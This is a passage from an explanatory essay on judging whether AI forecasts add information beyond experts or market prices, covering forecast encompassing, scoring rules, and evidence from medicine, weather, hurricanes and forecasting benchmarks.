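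Granger and Newbold wanted econometric models to pass this test against purely statistical extrapolations from past data. Greater accuracy alone was too easy a standard, because forecasters who used econometric models could also draw on information that the extrapolations could not include.

In 1986 Chong and Hendry proposed the concept of forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if the other contains no additional information about the outcome. As Ericsson and Marquez (1993) explain in *Encompassing the Forecasts of U.S. Trade Balance Models*, the test is whether the second model's forecasts can predict the first model's errors. They extended the test and applied it to six models' forecasts of the US trade balance for 1985–87. They found evidence of misspecification in all six, including the most accurate.

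The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* gives an artificial example in which the test agrees with the accuracy ranking. The two forecasts have mean squared errors of 8.81 and 0.17. The more accurate forecast helps predict the other's errors, with a coefficient of 0.83, while the reverse coefficient is 0.01, which is not a detectable effect.

The two comparisons can give different results. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, argues that a low mean squared error is necessary but not sufficient for good forecasts. The algebra above supports this for encompassing. A forecast that a rival cannot correct has the lower squared error, by the Pythagorean formula. But the AI that sees only the database also has a lower squared error than the appraiser, who can still correct part of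 its error.

Bates and Granger's own example shows how to misread a positive weight. They compared two simple models that predicted the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries, one assuming growth by a constant amount each year and the other by a constant percentage. Clements reports a later recalculation for 1950–65:

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Constant amount | 263.3 |
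| Constant percentage | 84.4 |
| 16% constant amount, 84% constant percentage | 78.8 |
| Constant percentage, corrected for its past average error | 77.0 |

The constant-amount model was about three times worse than the other model, yet a combined forecast that gave it a weight of 16% was more accurate than the better model alone. Combining them helped because the better model tended to predict too much output and the worse one too little. Adjusting the better model by its own past average error worked slightly better than combining the two. After both models had received that adjustment, the best weight on the worse one was −0.22.

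A positive correction weight can therefore arise because the rival knows something the AI doesn't, or because the AI has a fault that anyone could correct using its record. Suppose an AI doubles every departure from the average price, so that it values a house worth 10 above the average at 20 above. A rival who values every house at the average knows nothing about individual houses, but their estimate still gets a correction weight of one half, because moving the AI's estimate halfway to the average makes it exactly right. To find out whether an expert has information that an AI lacks, an analyst should recalibrate the AI before calculating the weight.

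*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) shows that the usual tests can disagree for this reason. In one test, both forecasts can have any weight. In a second, the weights must sum to one, and in Chong and Hendry's, the weight on the first forecast is fixed at one. If the AI that doubles every departure had a rival whose estimates were pure noise, the rival would get no weight in the first test but a positive weight in the second. Clements and Harvey define encompassing by the first test.

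These weights assume that the analyst knows the true averages. Diebold and Lopez point out that combining forecasts with the true best weights can't do worse than using the better forecast alone, but that combining them with weights estimated from a short record may, because of sampling error. Simple averages often do at least as well as estimated weights. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the same correction weight for the Brier score and estimate it for language models that forecast events. They distinguish a model's "replacement advantage" (whether it is more accurate than the existing forecast) from its "combination value" (whether it can improve that forecast).

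### Other scores

These results depend on squared error because the average outcome is the estimate that minimizes it. Other scores have different best estimates. For absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction, the best estimate is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

The house in the earlier example sells for 299 nine times out of ten and for 309 otherwise. An AI that estimates 300 has an expected error of zero, but its average absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for an appraiser who always estimates 299. So an expert can beat an AI on absolute error even when the AI's expected error is zero given everything the expert knows. For the result to hold for absolute error, the unforeseeable-error standard would have to require that the outcome be equally likely to fall above or below the AI's estimate, given what the expert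 knows.

Granger (1999) concludes in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that the average is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. In general, a forecaster needs to supply the whole range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Clements describes an important exception for combining forecasts. When forecasts and outcomes follow a normal distribution or one of its close relatives, the best weights are the same for almost any score, and only a constant added to the combined forecast changes. A rival forecast that gets no weight under squared error therefore gets none under these other scores.

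Yes-or-no outcomes are simpler because one probability describes everything about them. Statisticians call a score proper if, like Brier's, it rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. If an expert can't correct an AI's probability when she sees it, that probability is the true one given everything she knows. No other probability she could state would have a better expected score under any proper rule, so the AI's expected score is at least as good as hers on all of them.

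The size of the AI's advantage still depends on the scoring rule. If the AI's forecast is 90%, the expert's is 70%, and she has no way to correct the AI's forecast, she expects her own to do worse by 0.04 on the Brier score and by about 0.12 on the log score.

If the AI wins on one proper score and the expert wins on another, this therefore shows that someone who sees both forecasts can correct either of them. Suppose an AI gives a 100% chance to events that happen 99% of the time, and an expert gives them 80%. The AI has the better Brier score, 0.01 against the expert's 0.046. It loses on the log score, where its penalty is infinite the first time such an event fails to happen. Both forecasts should be 99%. Clements and Harvey find that the condition for one probability forecast to encompass another is the same under the log and Brier scores.

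The result about calibration also extends to every proper score. Suppose an expert's best estimate is a 50% chance of rain every day, while a calibrated AI gives 30% on half the days and 70% on the other half. The AI's Brier score is 0.21 and hers is 0.25, and its log score is 0.61 and hers is 0.69 (lower is better for both). When the AI's errors are unforeseeable, its probabilities average out to hers in every group of cases that she can distinguish from the rest. They are her probabilities spread further apart, and as long as forecasts stay calibrated, spreading them never worsens a proper score.

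In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the Pythagorean formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It applies if the AI is calibrated and multiaccurate with respect to a set of rivals, so that its errors are nearly uncorrelated with each rival's estimates. These conditions are less demanding than multicalibration. The formula then holds approximately for a family of scores, including those behind linear and logistic regression, with each score using its own measure of distance in place of the squared gap.

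*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI can also win on many scores at once without being calibrated or even right on average. Its example amounts to predicting whether a light is on. A coin toss sets each of several switches, and the light is on when an odd number of them are up. Each rival sees only one switch, which reveals nothing about the light, so the best Brier score a rival can get is 0.25, by always saying 50%. The AI sees all the switches. It gives a 100% chance that the light is on when it is on, and 50% when it is off. Its Brier score is 0.125, and it matches or beats every rival in the example under any convex score, which is roughly one where each further step away from the truth adds at least as large a penalty as the last.

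Yet the AI's forecasts average 75%, and the light is on only half the time. A rival who knew these two averages could foresee that the forecasts are too high, and could halve the AI's Brier score to 0.0625 by subtracting 25 percentage points from each forecast. So an AI can be superior on every score in this large family and still make errors that are foreseeable, even to rivals who know almost nothing about the switches.

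Casacuberta and colleagues also identify a stronger guarantee that does require something close to unforeseeable errors. Under this guarantee, the AI's advantage over each rival on real outcomes is about the same as the advantage calculated by assuming that events happen with the AI's stated probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues had shown that calibration and multiaccuracy are enough for this, and Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a form of each is also necessary. Under the Brier score, this calculated advantage is the average squared gap between the AI's probabilities and the rival's, so anyone with both sets of forecasts can work it out before any outcome is known.

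## Accurate systems whose errors experts can foresee: medicine and weather

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of an observer who knows better than a good formula. Suppose the formula uses facts such as a professor's age and interests to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it puts the chance at 90%. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg can tell before seeing the figure that it will be too high, because the formula does not account for broken legs. The observer can foresee this error even if the formula is more accurate on every other night.

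Meehl himself favoured formulas. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, which he published with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989, reports that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many such exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas on questions of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially more accurate in at most 16% of the studies. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews, even though interviews are where one would expect them to hear about broken legs.

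These findings are compatible with Meehl's example. Suppose an observer thinks she sees a broken leg on 25 evenings when the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema. On 5 of them she is right, and he stays at home. On the other 20 he only has a limp, and he goes to the cinema on 18. If she predicts every time that he will stay at home, she does much worse than the formula. But he goes on only 72% of the 25 evenings, so she could beat the formula by lowering its 90% to 72%. Experts who override a formula too often may have useful information that it lacks but give that information too much weight.

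### Emergency doctors and a nine-item score

Alur and colleagues tested whether emergency doctors have knowledge of this kind. They studied 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help with this decision. The score runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine items, including blood pressure, pulse, fainting and heart failure. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

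The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They counted three outcomes as bad: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one. The researchers then compared the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score:

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
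|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule that admits patients with a score above 1 is right more often than the doctors (60% against 55%) and catches nearly as many bad outcomes. On these rounded figures, it would have avoided about 190 unnecessary admissions but sent home about 15 more patients who went on to have a bad outcome. Someone who thinks a missed case is more than about a dozen times as bad as an unnecessary admission would still prefer the doctors' decisions. The most accurate rule in the table sends home more than a quarter of the patients who have bad outcomes, which few doctors would accept. So the score meets the accuracy standard if both kinds of mistake count equally.

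To find out whether the doctors knew anything that the score left out, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine items. Any rule that uses only those items, including the score, must treat both patients in a pair alike. The researchers then swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs and counted the mistakes again. A swap changes the count only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Doctors who knew nothing useful beyond the nine items would have admitted the right patient in about half of these pairs, so swaps would reduce the count about as often as they increased it.

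Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse, 2 made them better and 956 changed nothing. If the doctors had been guessing in the 44 pairs where the swap made a difference, they would have done this well about once in 18 billion attempts. Detecting this took a large sample because doctors rarely treated matching patients differently. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which chance could explain.

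Someone who knew both a patient's score and the doctor's decision could therefore improve on the score by raising the estimated risk if the doctor had admitted the patient and lowering it if not. Some of the score's errors may also have been foreseeable before it was calculated. For example, blood-thinning drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A doctor who learns that a patient takes one can expect, before adding up the points, that the score will understate the risk, just as Meehl's observer can expect an error after learning of the broken leg. The swap test can't confirm that such errors were foreseeable, because it shows that doctors knew something but not what they knew.

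The Glasgow-Blatchford score dates from 2000 and is far simpler than a modern AI. The test shows that no program, however sophisticated, could capture all of the doctors' knowledge from the score's nine items alone. The test did not cover programs that read the whole medical record, and such a program might leave the doctors with nothing to add. But a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have no record of taking blood thinners, and then only someone who asks will find out. Researchers could settle the question for any particular AI by repeating the test with pairs of patients to whom it gives the same risk.

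The decision to admit a patient may also affect the outcome. Patients in hospital can receive urgent treatment, which counts as a bad outcome, while similar patients at home might recover without it. The doctors would then seem to have picked the right patient when their decision had partly caused the result. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on urgent treatment, and because the study also counts patients who come back. But their test does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

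The problem is worse where experts act to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, applied a version of the test to college advisers at Georgia State University who worked alongside an algorithm that flagged students at risk. Five kinds of help the advisers gave were linked to students' results in ways the recorded data couldn't explain. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances, which may explain why. But Schechtman and colleagues proved that such data alone can't establish that experts directed their help to the right students.

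### Chest X-rays

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah extended the idea to more capable programs that classify chest X-rays. They grouped images that a whole class of algorithms could not usefully tell apart, then checked whether radiologists' readings still predicted the diagnosis within each group. The algorithms often did better than the radiologists on average, but the radiologists' judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

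Analysts could identify those patients beforehand, but not which way the algorithm would err. They had to compare its estimate with the radiologist's reading to learn that for a particular patient, so these errors could be corrected once the estimate was seen.

In an experiment reported in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists make such corrections themselves. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not reliably improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same image.

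Some patient histories might make an error foreseeable, if they contain something as telling as a broken leg. The experiment measured the quality of the final diagnoses but didn't test whether radiologists could predict the AI's errors before seeing its output. Current AI models can also read a written history with the image, so an expert whose only advantage was the history may have lost that advantage.

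### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts allow much larger tests, although the expert that AI is compared with is usually another computer model. Physics-based models use equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

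Over all land outside Antarctica in 2020, all three AI models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most forecast ranges. Zhang and colleagues then looked only at cases that broke the local record for that month, going back to 1979. There were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, with a single heatwave contributing many of them. HRES was more accurate on these cases at almost every range. The AI models underestimated temperatures in record heat, overestimated them in record cold, and underestimated record winds. Their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

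That error isn't foreseeable, because nobody knows in advance which days will break a record. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast under squared error is 40°C. If the record is broken, the temperature will be 42 or 44°C, so the forecast will be 3 degrees too low on average. If the record is broken by more than 2 degrees, the forecast will be 4 degrees too low. A forecaster who always said 40°C on days with these odds would never forecast a record, although two in five of those days would set one, but nobody could improve the forecast the day before.

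*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against reading the results as proof that AI models can't forecast unprecedented weather. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran two further checks. The first counted false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES still did better than the AI models. The second covered cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, since a forecaster can identify those cases beforehand, and HRES was again more accurate. However, when Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a coarser grid, the AI models did better on the wind records that both sides had forecast, at least when judged against one standard reconstruction of past weather.

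Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking of the models depends on the score used. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. HRES generally scored best when they counted only the cases in which a record was broken. When they used a score that also penalized false alarms, Aurora usually scored best, and HRES did worse than every AI model at longer ranges.

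The reason is that HRES forecasts records much more often than Aurora. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were correct and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast only 38, of which 27 were correct. For wind, HRES forecast about as many records as occurred, though most of its forecasts were wrong. Aurora forecast 15 wind records for every 100 that occurred, and missed 90% of the actual records.

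AI models trained to minimize their average error forecast roughly the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather. HRES therefore resembles the earlier example of an AI that adds noise to an expert's best estimate, and its most extreme forecasts tend to be too extreme. Biegert and colleagues' analysis fits this account. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. At longer ranges, HRES was by far the worst calibrated.

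Measured by squared error, HRES made more errors that were correctable on sight than the AI models did. It isn't necessarily the worse choice for issuing warnings, because the score on which it lost penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. An official who fears an unannounced heatwave may want misses to be penalized more heavily.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

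Because a single forecast can't express how likely a record is, forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or differ in other ways. If 10 out of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 20%. AI developers now build ensembles too, and in October 2026 two teams compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022.

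Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles over land. Their score covers both the chance of a record and its size, and counts misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, they scored 2–10% better on heat and 9–17% better on cold. Three of the four also scored 16–19% better on wind records at two days, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse.

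For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew at levels further beyond the old records. At the most extreme level tested, they scored 55–62% better than the physics-based ensemble in forecasts two days ahead. But only 28 cases in the year reached that level, and for three of the four AI ensembles the gain came entirely from giving less probability to extremes that never happened. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score that counts only the 28 cases.

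Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a similar advantage for heat on a finer grid. Three days ahead, Brier scores for record heat were 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21% better for WeatherGen, a second AI system. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

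So newer AI models have overtaken the physics-based ensemble on record heat and, in most tests, on record cold, while results for wind are mixed. Wessel and colleagues also found that the AI models' probabilities of record heat needed little correction on average. Heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, but 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. Someone who knew the ensemble's track record in this test could tell that its probabilities of record heat were too low on average.

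They also fitted a simple statistical adjustment to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to those from 2022. It improved the Brier score for record heat three days ahead by 14%, so forecasters could have corrected some of the ensemble's errors before knowing the outcome. Even after this correction, both AI ensembles remained more accurate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite error at their most extreme level for heat, where the physics-based ensemble gave records about eight times too much probability. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the teams set different thresholds. They also measured the weather differently. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's own estimates of the weather at the start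 of each forecast. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the starting estimates, but only 317,268 were records in both.

The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7–19% depending on the model and the hour. To foresee which way a model will err on extremes, a forecaster must therefore know which measurements its predictions will be judged against.

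### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting offers a clearer case of foreseeable error. The European Centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but greatly underestimated their strength. Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10, reports in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model's strength forecasts were worse than ones based only on how past storms behaved. A forecaster who knows this can predict, before seeing the model's next forecast, that it will probably underestimate the storm's strength. The model's developers also knew about the problem, and in August 2026 they introduced a simple correction that cut the error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet cover the ensembles that forecasters mostly use, so Lowry warned that those would continue to underestimate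 storms' strength this season.

This model forecast hurricane paths better than the experts did, but its wind forecasts were badly biased and did not beat theirs. A claim that AI outperforms experts, under either standard, therefore has to name the quantity being forecast.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has no such obvious fault, and it competes directly with human experts at the US National Hurricane Center. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez et al., 2026) found that the model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths in 2025 at ranges of 12 to 72 hours. By early September 2026, its lead had reached as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the model also beat the official forecasts of storms' strength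 at most ranges in 2025. In 2026, the two were about level on strength.

A program that combines several models according to their past performance, and corrects their known biases as the season goes on, made the most accurate strength forecasts of 2026 up to September. Its success suggests that a rule could correct some of the models' strength errors on sight, without further judgement from a forecaster.

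Human forecasters seem to add most when a storm strengthens very quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts predicted rapid strengthening better than the models did in 2025. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters caught more of these events and did better on a measure that counts false alarms. They had seen model forecasts before issuing their own, so here too they seem to have corrected errors they could see in those forecasts. But the comparison is with the models in general, so it doesn't show that forecasters could correct DeepMind's. In fact, Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that forecasters credited that model with helping them predict rapid changes in strength.

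Forecasters can also correct one model by comparing it with another. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the physics-based ensembles predicted a slower storm, with landfall further west, than the AI models did. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least a day late. A forecaster who saw both forecasts and trusted the AI models' better record could have said in advance which way the physics-based ensembles were probably wrong. One storm is too little to test the rule of trusting the AI models when the two disagree, although their lead over the whole season supports it.

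The official forecasts had their own directional bias in 2025. They tended to place Atlantic storms too far to the north-east or east-north-east, and the bias grew with the length of the forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues found this after the season, so it may not help anyone predict errors in later years.

The forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. When a model's predicted path jumps, they usually move the official forecast only part of the way, because people planning an evacuation need advice that doesn't change every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. This caution can make the next official revision partly predictable, as Nordhaus found with economic forecasts. Because the official forecast isn't always the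 forecasters' best estimate, they may have known which way DeepMind's model was likely to be wrong even when it beat the official forecast.

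## Event forecasting, where both standards have been measured

Researchers compare AI with people who have long forecasting records and with prediction markets on questions about elections, interest rates and other world events. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, the price is in effect a forecast of a 70% chance. Researchers can test whether an AI's forecasts are more accurate than these prices, and whether someone who already knows the price would forecast better by also using the AI's forecast.

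### Level with superforecasters

By July 2026 several AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters, people who consistently do well in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the outcomes in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

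The test has dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. Market questions come from platforms where people are already forecasting the same events, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions suit a program that can look up a lot of data and work out how often something has happened before.

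The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one measured would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary rankings. The institute concludes that the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

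The superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, though the company has a stake in the answer because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients. It argues that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the same test, made the opposite complaint, that the test was unfair to the models. It compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters,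 and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member. This complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which is itself a group of models.

Tournaments with current human competitors avoid the problem of an old baseline, and their results support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In another Metaculus contest, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, according to *Tetlock Among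 the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved.

On the accuracy standard, then, the best AI systems and the best people are about equal. This is a reason to expect that each can still correct the other, because the correction weight between equally accurate forecasters who sometimes disagree is one half. Averaging their two forecasts lowers the Brier score by a quarter of the average squared gap between them, so with a typical gap of 10 percentage points the score falls by 0.0025.

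Nobody can calculate that gap from the July result, because the 2024 superforecasters never saw the questions that the 2026 systems answered. Calculating it requires two sets of forecasts for the same events, made at the same time. Market prices are an easy source of one set for many events, but an AI can copy them.

### Copying a public price

An AI that repeats the market price on every question gets the same Brier score as the market. If the market is good, the AI will beat most people, but it gives no new information to anyone who can look up the price. Its errors are as hard to correct as the market's, so it would also do well on the unforeseeable-error standard.

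Good Judgment cites the Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when its instructions included them. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the current top systems also follow market prices closely.

A high correlation with the price doesn't prove that a forecaster adds nothing, since its small departures from the price could all be in the right direction. But early models' departures seem to have made their forecasts less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) examined the market questions in the original ForecastBench study. The best model overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on these questions, while the price given in its instructions scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating the price. A different model did best on these questions, and its score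 of 0.096 matched the price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, reports a similar pattern across ForecastBench as of August 2026. It counts 442 forecasters that did worse than the market price they had seen, and none that clearly beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. The post is informal and deserves little weight, but if its count is right, a forecaster could rank above superforecasters on market questions and still add little information to the market price.

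An experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows directly how seeing a price can raise a model's score and lower its usefulness. They asked language models the same 4,974 questions twice, once with an outside forecast in view and once without. The outside forecast came from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model:

| | Outside forecast hidden | Outside forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own Brier score** | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
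| **Average gap from the outside forecast** | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| **Improvement from combining the two** | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

Models that saw the outside forecast were more accurate, but combining their forecasts with it helped less than half as much as it did for models that hadn't seen it. A leaderboard based on Brier scores would therefore rank the models that saw it higher, even though they are less useful to someone who already has the outside forecast. Tiwari and colleagues say the results are consistent with the models imitating the outside forecast, but don't prove that imitation alone made combining less helpful.

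Blocking direct access to prices may not be enough, because a system that searches the news can find them there. Good Judgment describes a test in which the *Financial Times* had an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market. In explaining its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

To measure added information, researchers therefore have to hide the price from the AI while it makes its forecast. They then combine the AI's forecast with the price and check whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone on questions not used to set the weights. They should also recalibrate the price first, so that the AI gets no credit for correcting a bias visible in the price's own track record.

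Closeness to the market price can't replace this test, because a system that copied the price would score perfectly. Alur and colleagues did use closeness to check quickly that news searches helped their system. On about 1,750 markets that hadn't closed yet, the average squared gap between its forecasts and current prices fell from 0.091 to 0.052 when it could search.

### The AIA Forecaster and the market

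The investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster on top of OpenAI's o3 model. For each question, ten agents search the news independently and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent identifies where they disagree, searches further to settle those points, and changes the average of their probabilities only if it has high confidence in the change. A final step moves the resulting probability away from 50%.

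Alur and colleagues blocked access to the main prediction-market sites, except when they deliberately supplied prices. They compared the system with superforecasters on ForecastBench questions and with market prices on a harder set of questions about politics, economics and technology:

| | 498 ForecastBench questions | 1,610 questions from active markets |
|---|---|---|
| **AIA Forecaster** | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
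| **Superforecasters' median** | 0.1110 | – |
| **Market price** | – | 0.1106 |
| **AIA Forecaster and price combined** | – | 0.106 |

The system's small lead over the superforecasters could be due to chance. It trailed the market by a larger margin, which was nearly statistically significant. A program that repeated the market price would have easily beaten the system on the harder questions.

Yet combining the system's forecast with the price worked better than using the price alone. The best combination gave the AI about a third of the weight (95% confidence interval 12–47%), so when the two disagreed, the outcome tended to fall somewhat on the AI's side of the price. These scores imply, by the formula for the correction weight, that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the AI was far from copying the price.

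The market was thus more accurate than the AI, but someone who saw both forecasts could have improved on either. A price can be the best single forecast available and still contain an error that a less accurate forecaster can help correct. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's comparison between an efficient AI and the share prices of large companies, although these markets were much smaller, and some had traded only 5,000 contracts.

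The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets, each used on five dates, so they provide less evidence of how much the AI knew than 1,610 separate events would. Alur and colleagues also did not recalibrate the market price, so some of the AI's weight may reflect a bias in the price rather than the AI's knowledge.

The ForecastBench and active-market tests were also retrospective, as the review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out. The researchers asked the system about events that had already happened and tried to restrict its searches to earlier news. But web pages get updated, so a search for an old share price can return a page that shows the current one. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. When they replaced the system's forecasts on the most affected questions with 50%, as if it knew nothing about them, its ForecastBench score before the final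 adjustments worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

They also ran a small test on markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but with so few questions, that difference is too small to show which was more accurate. Without searches, the system scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

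Combining the AI's forecast with the market price doesn't always help. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the AI alone scored 0.075 and the price 0.097 (lower is better). The best-fitting combination gave the AI 87% of the weight, but on questions left out of the fitting, the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 42% to 100%, so the price could have been nearly as useful as the AI or no use at all. Added information is much harder to measure than accuracy in a sample this small.

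### A lean towards 50%

Before the final adjustment, the AIA Forecaster's probabilities tended to be too close to 50%. For example, Alur and colleagues write that a language model might give 60% for an event with a true chance of about 85%. Even when the outcome was certain, models often gave 95%, citing the possibility of something unexpected. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from training on people's ratings of models' answers. Prompting the models for bolder forecasts did little to correct it.

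Someone who knows about this lean can correct a forecast after seeing it, even if they know nothing about the event, by raising it if it is above 50% and lowering it if it is below. Someone who also knows about the event can sometimes foresee the error before seeing the forecast. For example, if she has good reason to think that a bill will almost certainly pass, she can expect the AI's forecast to be too low.

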